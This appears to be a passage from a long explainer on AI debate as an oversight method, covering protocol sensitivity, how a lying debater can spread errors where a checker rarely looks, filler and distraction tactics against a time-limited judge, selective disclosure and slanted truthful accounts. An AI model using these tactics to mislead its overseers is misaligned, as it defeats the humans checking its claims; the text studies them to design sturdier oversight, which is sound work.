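If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about 1/4) of finding one that doesn't support it. If he checks ten different papers at random, he has at least a 96% chance of exposing her.

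Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption. A single false one is enough to overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. If only one is false, ten checks have a 20% chance of finding it. Under the protocol, Bob doesn't have to check them, because he can win by objecting that the claim is too sensitive. The same calculation applies to the cases in between.

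| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be false if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds a false one | Sensitivity (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

### How well can a lie hide?

The last column shows the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which Bob calculates in step 2. If Alice's main claim is false, she must have given wrong answers to a set of sub-claims that together reverse the conclusion. To spread the errors, she chooses such a set at random, in a way that makes the highest probability of any one answer being wrong as low as possible. If that probability is ε, then ρ = 1/ε. With 66 papers, her best plan is to choose 17 at random, so each answer has a 17/66 chance of being wrong and ρ is 66/17.

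Formally, ρ is the largest possible value of

Σ w(S), where every w(S) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the w(S) of all sets S containing i add up to at most 1.

The sum runs over every set S of sub-claims whose reversal would reverse the conclusion.

Bob faces the opposite problem. He gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He also keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. By a standard theorem, his smallest sum equals the liar's largest, so it is also ρ. If he picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, he hits an error with probability at least 1/ρ, wherever the liar has put it. The number ρ also measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

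Each further level gives Bob another chance to miss the lie. If the current claim is false, his choice leads to another false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so after d levels he catches Alice with a probability of at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64. If they repeat the debate 200 times, he has at least a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If Alice is right and answers correctly, she wins every run. If she split each claim into 99 parts, an exhaustive check after three levels would have to cover 970,299 sub-claims.

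Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. For any checking strategy, some set of errors could reverse the conclusion while lying mostly where the checker doesn't look. A checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρ^d chance of finding one of these errors. To be right 95% of the time with ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), the checker needs at least 58 questions. This holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument laid out. The 2023 protocol doesn't break the limit, because the total includes the questions Bob settles for himself, and he has to read every step even though the judge checks only one.

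The new protocol protects the true side on every question, while prover-estimator debate does so only on average. Each debater's honest strategy is also the best one whatever the opponent does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. The researchers expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't trained any models with the protocol.

The proof assumes that the judge is always right about the final sub-claim. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time. Over 200 runs with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice would lose about 10 and a liar who hid her errors as well as possible would lose about 13, so it would be hard to tell them apart.

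### Robust truths and narrow ones

A truth that rests on many sources is therefore defensible when it has more evidence than it needs. Suppose the builder who blames the gutter lists twelve signs of a leak, any eight of which would be enough to prove his case. If he is wrong, at least five of the signs must be false, so the homeowner has at least a 5/12 chance of exposing him by checking one at random. If his case needs all twelve signs, it can fail because of a single false one, and her chance of finding it may be only 1/12. So extra evidence helps an honest builder much more than a dishonest one, who has to invent more of it and is easier to catch.

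A true claim that depends on a narrow margin gets no such help. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Alice's claim is as true as it would be with 90, but she still loses under the October 2026 protocol unless she can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion. Bob can defeat her simply by pointing out, truthfully, that one error would overturn her case.

Long proofs are an extreme case because every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, for mathematical sub-claims and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They think it is natural to distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many rough human judgements. It is reasonable for a judge to distrust such arguments, but some true answers will lose as a result.

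A judge may not need a second debater when a conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share of the answers behind it were wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) studied computations that consult human judgement many times. They proved that a judge can verify a robust result by questioning a single AI system and spot-checking some of its answers. The smaller the share of wrong answers the result can tolerate, the more checks the judge needs. They suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing a question or by taking the majority answer from several people, which would also reduce the effect of a judge's occasional mistakes. Their method doesn't work for a conclusion that depends on every answer being right, because the judge would have to check them all.

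Chen and colleagues see this as a way to avoid two assumptions they find unrealistic: that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't have to know anything about the 99 papers. He works out some probabilities and picks a paper, which the judge could do without him. Random inspection alone protects the true side, without any insight from an opponent. In an ordinary debate, a Bob who knows which paper is fraudulent can pick it directly. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use such knowledge to protect some of the narrower truths as well, for instance by drawing on Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

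## What happens when the truth rests on many small pieces of evidence?

Diffuse evidence consists of many items that are each weak alone and settle a question only together. It can be a problem for a debater when the judge has limited patience. If she can say that 66 of 99 papers support her, she conveys a lot of evidence in one sentence. If she has to present the papers one at a time, the debate may end before they add up to much.

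*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a simple model. The world is a long list of facts, called features, and the debaters must answer a question with a number between 0 and 1. The correct number depends on some of the facts, and both debaters know all of them. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing facts. They can't misreport a fact, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

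The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each new fact, but will hear only N facts from each side. At the end, each debater loses points for the distance between their own answer and the judge's belief, and gains points for the distance between their opponent's answer and that belief. The judge's only other weakness is treating the facts as if nobody had selected them.

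If the answer depends on at most N facts, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 facts, this is no longer guaranteed. The winning answer can then differ from the truth by 1, the largest possible error, and on some questions the error averages 1/2.

### Unfair, unstable and distracting questions

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which these debates go especially badly.

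A question is unfair if one side needs more facts than the other. Suppose a gutter has six joints, all sound, and each debater can make five statements. Alice says the gutter is sound, so she has to report on all six joints. Bob says it leaks, and he only has to avoid helping her, so he can talk about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the bricks. If the judge assumes that an unreported joint almost certainly leaks, the judge will still believe Bob after Alice reports five sound joints.

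In an unstable debate, the last relevant fact can still change the verdict. Suppose six switches control a lamp, and the lamp is on if an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has seen five of them still thinks there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on. Debaters who foresee this will both answer 50%, which is wrong whether the lamp is on or off. If the judge instead believes that switches are usually down, each switch revealed to be up reverses the verdict, and the judge is confident in each new verdict.

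On other questions, a liar can raise distracting arguments that sound serious and take time to answer. The builder who blames rising damp might mention that the owner replaced the gutter last spring. His rival then has to use a turn to explain that this was the gutter at the back of the house. The judge is no closer to a decision, and she is less patient. The problem is worse when one objection takes several turns to answer, because a few of them can use up all of the honest builder's time.

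Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign for some of these failures. If the result changes a lot when the debaters swap speaking order, the debate is probably far from the truth. The lamp debate with the confident judge would fail this test, but a debate can pass it and still end far from the truth.

### Forty quiet months and three crashes

The favourable case in the model is independent evidence, where each fact bears on the answer separately. The judge's belief is then easiest to follow in log-odds. The strength of a fact is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Strengths add up, so each debater does best by presenting their strongest facts, and the judge finishes at

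prior log-odds + (total of one side's N strongest facts) − (total of the other side's N strongest facts)

Suppose a council rebuilt a road junction 43 months ago and has a report for each month since. Alice argues that the junction is safe, Bob argues that it is dangerous, and a councillor is the judge. Everyone agrees that a safe junction would have a crash in about 5% of months and a dangerous one in about 22%. Forty of the months had no crash and three had one. A month without a crash is about 1.22 times as likely at a safe junction as at a dangerous one, so it counts 0.2 for Alice, which is the natural logarithm of 1.22. A month with a crash is about 4.5 times as likely at a dangerous junction, so by the same calculation it counts 1.5 for Bob.

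The councillor starts with even odds, so her prior log-odds are 0. If she read every report, her log-odds would be 40 × 0.2 − 3 × 1.5 = 3.5, or about a 97% probability that the junction is safe. If each side gets only five arguments, Alice presents five quiet months, worth 1.0 in total. Bob presents his three crashes, worth 4.5, and fills his last two turns with irrelevant facts about the road signs. The councillor's log-odds end at −3.5, or about a 3% probability that the junction is safe.

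| Arguments per side | Alice's total | Bob's total | Judge's probability that the junction is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 22 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 48% |
| 23 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 52% |
| 40 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 97% |

Alice overtakes Bob only at 23 arguments each. With fewer, the councillor is more likely to be wrong than right. Without the filler, Bob would have to present quiet months once he ran out of crashes, and Alice would overtake him at 13 arguments each.

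Speaking order makes no difference here, so it gives no warning of the bad verdict. The incentives are just as bad, because debaters in the model choose their own answers and score by how close they are to the judge's final belief. With five arguments each, both would say that the junction has a 3% chance of being safe, and neither would defend the 97%.

The councillor's impatience is only part of the explanation. If she drew ten of the 43 reports at random, they would favour the right answer about 87% of the time, because they would do so whenever they included at most one crash. Ten reports mislead her in a debate because Bob chooses which crashes she hears about, and Alice has nothing equally strong to choose.

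In the model, a short debate helps whichever side has the strongest individual facts, which may well be the true side. Kovařík and Carey also showed that even fairly short debates get close to the truth if the facts can be ranked so that each matters at most half as much as the one before.

### Adding up the reports

Alice's obvious reply to Bob is that there were only three crashes in 43 months, but debaters in the model may state only single facts. The complexity proofs do allow claims about totals, which is one reason the judge has so little to read in the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Kovařík and Carey thought an especially promising way to improve their model was to let debaters make high-level claims and hold them to those claims later.

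Letting a debater summarise the evidence can prevent a judge's errors. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a question with five equally important aspects, each favouring one side or the other. The right answer is the one that most aspects favour. The debaters know all five aspects and can't lie, but the judge hears only two arguments in total. Even under the best rules, the judge decides at least three of the 32 possible combinations wrongly. The errors disappear if one debater may claim that three aspects favour him, and the other wins by proving that one of the three does not. This works because the opponent knows which items on a false list are false.

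The same should work at the junction if Bob has read all the reports. Suppose Alice says that forty months were quiet, but she is hiding a crash in each of three of them. That would be enough to reverse the conclusion, since 37 quiet months are worth 7.4 and six crashes are worth 9.0. Bob only has to name one of those three months to show that her claim is false.

If Bob doesn't know where the crashes are, the summary is much less useful. The councillor would have to read 25 of the 40 reports at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. That is no quicker than listening to 23 arguments from Alice. So a summary removes the restriction to single facts, but Alice needs either an informed opponent or the kind of wide margin that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires.

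Relying on many small pieces of evidence also makes the verdict depend on how much each piece is worth. Suppose all forty reports are accurate, but the new layout frightened many drivers into taking another route. A quiet month is then weaker evidence of safety. If each report is worth 0.11 instead of 0.2, the forty together are worth 4.4, and Bob's three crashes outweigh them. The change per report is small, from 1.22 times as likely to about 1.12 times, and the councillor can't detect it by checking the reports, because none of them is wrong.

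The items must be independent as well. If the council relied on one crash sensor that was broken for most of the period, the quiet reports from the months when it was broken are not evidence, however many there are. Bob can raise these objections, but then the debate is about how to interpret the reports, and the councillor has no simple fact to check.

### Drawing conclusions from silence

A more suspicious councillor could also consider what Bob leaves out. After citing his third crash, Bob started talking about road signs. If he had known of a fourth crash, he would surely have mentioned it. If the councillor knows that there are 43 monthly reports and that Bob has read them all, she can conclude that the other forty months were quiet. She reaches 97% confidence after only four arguments from each side.

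This works only if the debate is long enough for Bob to run out of crashes to cite. If each side had only three arguments, the judge would know only that there were at least three crashes. That is nearly certain at a dangerous junction and has about a 36% chance at a safe one, so she would put the probability that the junction is safe at about 26%. A trusting judge would put it at 2%, so suspicion helps, but the suspicious judge would still choose the wrong answer.

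Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1980s. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model provide verifiable information. Milgrom and Roberts reached four conclusions about the decision-maker:

- If she reasons well about strategy, and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want, she may not need competition at all.
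- If she lacks that skill or knowledge, competition is not generally enough.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition reduces her need for both.
- In other settings, she needs competition together with a sophisticated scepticism.

Competition may be unnecessary for getting evidence disclosed. Suppose a single builder has measured the moisture in the wall but doesn't mention the result. If the homeowner knows that he took a reading and which answer he wants her to believe, she can assume the reading is the worst possible for his case. He is then better off showing her any reading except the worst. But if she doesn't know that he took a reading, she can't infer anything from his silence.

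Debaters have opposed interests, so debate seems to be one of the favourable settings. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises Milgrom and Roberts's result that if some party wants the truth known, whatever it is, then everything comes out in the only equilibrium. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) similarly finds that when disclosure is free and verifiable, competition leads to the right decision in every equilibrium. In that model, however, a party can prove exactly what the truth is in one disclosure. Alice also wants the truth known, but her five quiet months don't prove it.

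Gentzkow and Kamenica state a related assumption of their model, that no party can drown out the others with useless messages and that the receiver can process everything without time or effort. That assumption fails at the junction because the councillor has limited patience. Alice has a reason to reveal the forty quiet months because the two sides' interests are opposed, but she may not have time to do it.

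### How suspicious are real judges?

Glazer and Rubinstein's five-aspect question shows how much scepticism can help a judge. Suppose only one debater speaks, and he may present two aspects that favour him. A judge who accepts any two will be wrong in 10 of the 32 cases, because the debater can win with only two of the five in his favour. Now suppose the judge groups aspects 1, 2 and 3 together and 4 and 5 together, and requires both aspects to come from the same group. A debater with three or more aspects in his favour can always do this, but a debater with only two often can't. The number of errors falls to four, even though the judge hears no more evidence than before, because he draws a conclusion from what the debater could not say.

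People who argue seem to expect this kind of inference. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The students knew it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but had time to mention only one of them in reply. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Their explanation is that a listener would take any other reply as an admission that education had also got worse in Manila.

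But those students were choosing what to say, and judges may be less suspicious than speakers expect. In the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They expected receivers to be more sceptical about whatever they left out, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested receivers more directly, though without an opposing advocate. A sender saw noisy signals about a hidden number and wanted the receiver to guess high. The sender could show at most one signal in some sessions and at most three in others. The number of signals the sender saw was either equal to that limit, 10 or 50. Receivers knew both numbers. They became more sceptical when the sender had more signals to choose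 from, but their guesses were still too high.

In this game, even a perfectly sceptical receiver eventually learns almost nothing if the supply of signals keeps growing and the number shown stays fixed, because the sender can find a few excellent signals whatever the hidden number is. Farina and colleagues add that outside the laboratory, receivers often don't know how much evidence the sender had to choose from. Without knowing how many reports there were, the suspicious councillor couldn't have told whether Alice's five quiet months were the only quiet ones.

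A judge might instead let each side question the other about what it has left out. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court that allows this and found that, without appropriate safeguards, the questioning makes the court's decisions worse.

### A place for every item

Another remedy keeps the trusting judge but changes how the debaters share her attention. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, studied two debaters who each hold a large pool of true observations. One wants the judge to reach a high estimate and the other a low one. The judge simply averages what she sees. In their example, a fifth of the observations in each pool are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one debater shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and both get equal space, the judge estimates 6.5.

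Cao and Sun propose giving each observation its own share of space before anyone knows what it will show. An advocate who withholds an observation can't use its space for a better one. Under this rule, both advocates have the same amount of space, but the first fills a fifth of his with 9s, while the second, who has more evidence, fills four fifths of hers with 4s. The receiver sees 20% nines and 80% fours, which average 5.

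At the junction, each of the 43 reports would have its own place. Alice would fill 40 and Bob 3, and the councillor would reach 97% without having to suspect anyone. But she would have to take in all 43 reports, so the remedy doesn't help a judge who has time for only ten. Someone must also list the evidence in advance and stop the advocates from adding entries or splitting one result into several. The rule against moving space also matters, because in Cao and Sun's model, advocates who can move even a small part of their unused space to other observations start to withhold some that are mildly in their favour.

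A trusting judge can sometimes do well without such rules. Cao and Sun cite a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which the two sides of a lawsuit must pay to produce evidence, and the jury treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. As long as both sides produce some evidence, the jury decides as it would with full information.

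## What if the right answer is hard to put into words?

At the junction, Alice had good evidence but too many reports to present. An advocate can also be right but have little to present, because the reasons are hard to put into words or nobody knows them. Psychologists who study groups use the term "demonstrability" for the degree to which someone with the right answer can show others that it is right.

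### One correct member is enough

In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for a demonstrable answer:

- The group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic.
- The group has enough information to find the answer within that system.
- The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
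- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to them.

They called problems of this kind intellective. They put matters of judgement, such as which of two paintings is better, at the other end of the scale, since nobody can prove an answer right. The homeowner's damp wall falls in between. She and the builders agree that water runs downhill, but she may not know enough about walls to recognise a good diagnosis, and none of them has enough information until it rains.

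Groups working on intellective problems tend to follow a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins", in which the group adopts the right answer if one member has it, even if everyone else starts out wrong. But Laughlin found that a correct member usually needed at least one ally on questions of vocabulary and general knowledge. Someone who knows what a rare word means can't easily prove it to people who don't.

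A well-known example is the four-card selection task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The question is which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. Once somebody asks what would happen if the 7 had a vowel behind it, the others can see that this would break the rule, and that nothing behind the 4 could. When Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students this task, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six.

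### Arguments or confidence?

Groups could also do well by deferring to their most confident member, if that person is usually right. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence by showing people short written arguments from earlier participants, without indicating how sure the writers had been.

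Most of their tests used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

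| What people read after answering | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One opposing argument, three arithmetic puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| One opposing argument, Linda puzzle | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| One opposing argument drawn at random, Linda puzzle | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
| Arguments for both answers, Linda puzzle | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |

Nobody abandoned a right answer. The wording of the arguments can't explain this, because the same argument for "yes" persuaded only one of 26 people when the researchers instead asked whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct. People who felt sure of their wrong answer were no harder to persuade than those who felt less sure.

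The pattern also held in conversation. Among 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the Linda puzzle alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups had at least one member who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of those groups, only one member had solved it and all the others had disagreed.

Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of them, the correct answer won out in 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member. Confidence mattered more on the third, a trick question about a stamp collector's repeated purchases and sales. There the correct answer won out in only 8 of 13 such groups, and the most confident child often prevailed. The children who were right had sound reasons, but the researchers suggest that they may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate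 who was defending the intuitive answer.

### Passing the answer on

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether a right answer could spread beyond a small group. They seated 226 French students in 12 groups averaging 19 people and gave them two puzzles, including a version of the Linda puzzle. Students in half the groups could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while the rest could only look at their neighbours' answers.

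In the discussion groups, the right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour, starting with 2 of 14 students in one group and 3 of 24 in another. Students in the silent groups saw other people's answers but improved no faster than those working alone. One discussion group started with no correct members and stayed wrong to the end.

The researchers also passed written arguments about the Linda puzzle down a chain of eight sets of people. At each stage, they picked a complete argument from someone who had started out wrong and showed it to the next set. The arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning. People had not just memorised them, and some expanded a terse argument, apparently because they now understood the problem.

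However, the arguments had to be reasonably clear. Some participants read only a fragment, such as a remark that Linda's marital status made no difference. That remark is true and points to the solution, but fragments like it persuaded only 22% of those who had started with the usual wrong answer, while complete arguments persuaded 50%. An advocate who understands the right answer but explains it badly may therefore persuade fewer than half as many people as one who explains it fully.

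### Nobody was defending the wrong answer for a living

The members of these groups were cooperating, so nobody gained by defending a wrong answer, and anyone who saw the mistake could change sides. In a debate, the side defending the wrong answer has every reason to keep arguing, so the judge has to recognize the error without the help of a concession.

The 55 participants who read arguments for both answers to the Linda puzzle were the most like judges. Five were right before reading and 26 were right afterwards. The true side had a much better argument, since it gained 21 people and lost none. But only 47% ended up right, so the false side would still have won a majority vote. These readers had committed to an answer first and couldn't ask questions, so a patient judge might do better.

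The false side could probably do better too. The people who wrote the arguments for the wrong answer believed it, and mostly just pointed out that the puzzle doesn't give Linda's marital status. A hired advocate would look for a cleverer argument, like the one a Swiss group came up with. A member of that group had the right answer, but the group rejected it on the grounds that Linda could be a widow, so "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone. Trouche and colleagues thought this objection was defensible and left the group out of their analysis. A debater could raise the same objection just to confuse the issue.

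Demonstrability also depends on what the audience already knows. Trouche and colleagues discuss Levin and Druyan's (1993) finding that 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking about it. The problem required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, which is how fast something turns. A dot on the rim of a wheel travels faster than a dot near the hub, although both go round in the same time. Students who didn't know that distinction may have had better arguments for the wrong answer than for the right one. An expert debating before a lay judge could face the same difficulty and have to teach the judge the missing concept first.

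### Knowledge that its holder can't explain

Even the ideal audience can't help an advocate who doesn't know why they are right. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but can't say how. This is called tacit knowledge.

Suppose the builder who blames the gutter has seen hundreds of damp walls, and something about this stain seems wrong for rising damp. He can't say whether it is the colour, the edge or the smell. His rival has a moisture meter, a diagram and an answer to every question. If the homeowner judges only by the reasons they give, she should probably believe the rival.

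Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon in 2017 and took up this problem in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He hates making phone calls and can't explain why. His parents used to argue, reasonably, that calls were useful and his reluctance was silly. He had no answer, so he made the calls and was miserable. He also describes psychiatrists who persuade autistic patients that there is no good reason to flap their hands. The patients lose the argument and find another psychiatrist. Alexander writes that neurologists have some plausible theories about why the movements help, but that it would be unreasonable to expect the patients to know them.

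These disputes are about what suits the person who can't explain, so that person has some authority on the question. A judge could reasonably treat "I feel much worse when I stop" as evidence. Alexander claims more broadly that on some questions the easy arguments mostly favor one side and the hard arguments mostly favor the other. People who think a little harder may then move further from the truth, until they reach the hard arguments, which perhaps nobody has discovered yet. If so, more skill could hurt the true side for a while, which would contradict the growth claim.

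His main historical example is less convincing. He argues that many British intellectuals around 1900 had the better arguments for socialism, while those who resisted it for the sake of king, country or tradition were right. The example depends on his own view of socialism, and he admits that the traditionalists may have been right by coincidence.

### The case for boiling manioc

A better example comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which Alexander quoted at length in a *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex (2019). Bitter varieties of manioc (cassava), a root crop, can release dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of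 their day on this work.

Boiling the roots would be much quicker. It removes or reduces the bitterness and prevents the immediate symptoms, such as vomiting and diarrhoea. But according to Henrich, it doesn't remove enough cyanide from bitter varieties to prevent chronic poisoning, which can take years to appear.

Suppose a critic in the village proposes boiling the roots instead, and a traditional cook opposes her before the elders. The critic is wrong, but she has a demonstration and a good argument. She can boil some roots, eat them in front of everyone and invite the elders to come back in a week. She can also point to the hours the women would save. The cook can say only that her mother did it the long way. She has probably never seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because the method works.

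Unlike the experienced builder, who can detect something he can't describe, the cook may have no insight into cyanide at all. Whatever knowledge there is lies in the recipe she inherited.

An advocate in her position may be tempted to give a reason anyway. Henrich also describes a rule in Fiji that pregnant women must not eat shark, which can contain chemicals that cause birth defects. When anthropologists pressed them for a reason, the women said their babies would be born with shark skin. In a debate, an opponent could easily refute that explanation, and the judge might reject the rule as a result.

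The village dispute is imaginary, but Henrich offers some historical evidence that the right method is hard to work out. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the early 1600s without the Amazonian techniques. Some African groups later developed effective methods, but chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem there.

A reader, DirectedEvolution, challenged this account in a comment on Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019). The Tukanoans may have evolved a better ability to cope with cyanide, so their health might not be due to the recipe alone. Outbreaks of acute poisoning have also made people ill within hours, which would make the danger easy to notice. And the recipe probably came from generations of deliberate experiment, so somebody would once have known the reasons for at least some of the steps. The point about acute poisoning doesn't apply to Henrich's case,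 in which people have boiled the roots enough to feel well after eating them. The other two are harder to dismiss, but neither would help the cook argue for the recipe.

Henrich chose manioc because its dangers are hard to trace, so the example can't show how often the better argument is wrong. The disadvantage also isn't permanent, since a chemist could now measure the cyanide in both dishes and win the debate for the cook. The best-play claim would still hold if it assumed debaters who know the chemistry, but it wouldn't help a village that had to decide without a chemist.

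### When giving reasons changes the answer

Having to give reasons can also affect what people think. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The ratings of students who didn't give reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For those who gave reasons, the average was 0.11.

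Wilson and Schooler proposed that people think of reasons that sound plausible and are easy to express, which may not be the reasons they liked the jam, and then adjust their opinion to fit. A second experiment, on how students chose their courses, had similar results.

Later work supports the effect for some kinds of question. McMackin and Slovic (2000) asked people to judge how much others would like various advertisements, and those who gave reasons did worse. Giving reasons helped with factual estimates, such as the length of the Amazon. Schooler also found that describing a robber's face made witnesses worse at recognising him. When dozens of laboratories repeated that experiment in 2014, witnesses who described the face just before a line-up were about 16 percentage points less likely to pick the right man. The difference was 4 points when they described it 20 minutes before the line-up.

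None of these experiments involved a debate, and agreement with expert tasters is a debatable standard for judging jam. But they suggest a risk for debates in which advocates choose their own answers. If the experienced builder knows he will have to justify his diagnosis, he might talk himself into the one he finds easiest to defend. A judge who has to write reasons for a verdict could make the same mistake. The experiments give no reason to worry about this for a question like the four-card task.

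### Arguing from a track record

The builder who can't explain his diagnosis may still be able to show that he is usually right. Suppose records show that he has been right about 90% of damp walls and his rival about 60%. Suppose also that there are only two possible causes, the homeowner has no view of her own, and the builders' mistakes are unrelated. When the builders disagree, the odds in favour of the first are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or six to one. She can therefore give his answer a probability of about 86% without hearing any argument about the stains.

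This turns a judgement he can't explain into a claim he can demonstrate. AlphaFold earned much of its reputation in a similar way. The organisers of a regular contest compared its predicted protein shapes with structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Biologists didn't need to follow how the system arrived at each shape.

A track record is useful only if it covers many similar questions, the answers eventually become known without another argument, and someone counts the failures as well as the successes. Kahneman and Klein (2009) similarly concluded that expert intuition deserves trust only where there are regular cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them from feedback, and that the expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

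Damp walls can meet these conditions if somebody checks whether the repairs worked, but a one-off question, such as whether a new kind of treaty will prevent a war, can't. The manioc recipe has a long record, but everyone in the village follows it, so the elders have nobody to compare themselves with. Generations of villagers would have been just as healthy if half of the steps were useless. To find out, the elders would have to spend years tracking the health of people who only boil bitter manioc.

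A judge may also undervalue a track record when she has one. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* describes studies in which people rated imaginary reasoners. They preferred those who deliberated to those who relied on intuition, even when both were described as 95% accurate. The raters were assessing the quality of someone's reasoning, though, and might have been more even-handed if asked only whose answer to trust.

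More importantly for the truth advantage, an advocate's record supports whichever answer he gives. If the first builder sells gutters and decides to lie about this wall, the homeowner will still give his answer a probability of 86%, so his agent score difference is log 0.86 − log 0.86 = 0. He has a reason to be honest only if she or his later customers will find out about the lie and hold it against him. And if someone else assigns him the side he must argue, his record of choosing well is no evidence that the side is true.

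## Can a slanted account made of true statements beat an accurate one?

The councillor at the road junction went wrong because she heard only some of the reports. A judge can go wrong even when she has every report, because she still has to decide what they mean. An advocate may therefore be able to win with a slanted truthful account, which uses only true statements but selects or frames them to support one side.

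Suppose a firm launches one product a year. The first five failed, a new manager arrived, and the next five succeeded. An investor wants to know whether the eleventh will succeed. In fact, each product has had a 50% chance of success, and the manager made no difference.

Alice accurately explains that the success rate never changed and that the order of the results was luck. Bob truthfully recites the five failures, the manager's arrival and the five successes, and lets the investor conclude that the new management caused the improvement.

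The investor can compare the two accounts by asking how probable each makes the record. Suppose she starts with no idea of the success rate θ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With one constant rate, the probability of this exact record is

∫ θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵ dθ = 1/2772

With one unknown rate before the manager and a fresh one afterwards, it is

∫ (1 − θ)⁵ dθ × ∫ θ⁵ dθ = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36

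Bob's account fits the record 77 times better. It also gives a much more optimistic forecast, because it counts only the last five results. The chance that the next product succeeds is 6/7 on his account and 1/2 on Alice's. Even if Alice could name the exact rate of 50%, his account would still fit 28 times better.

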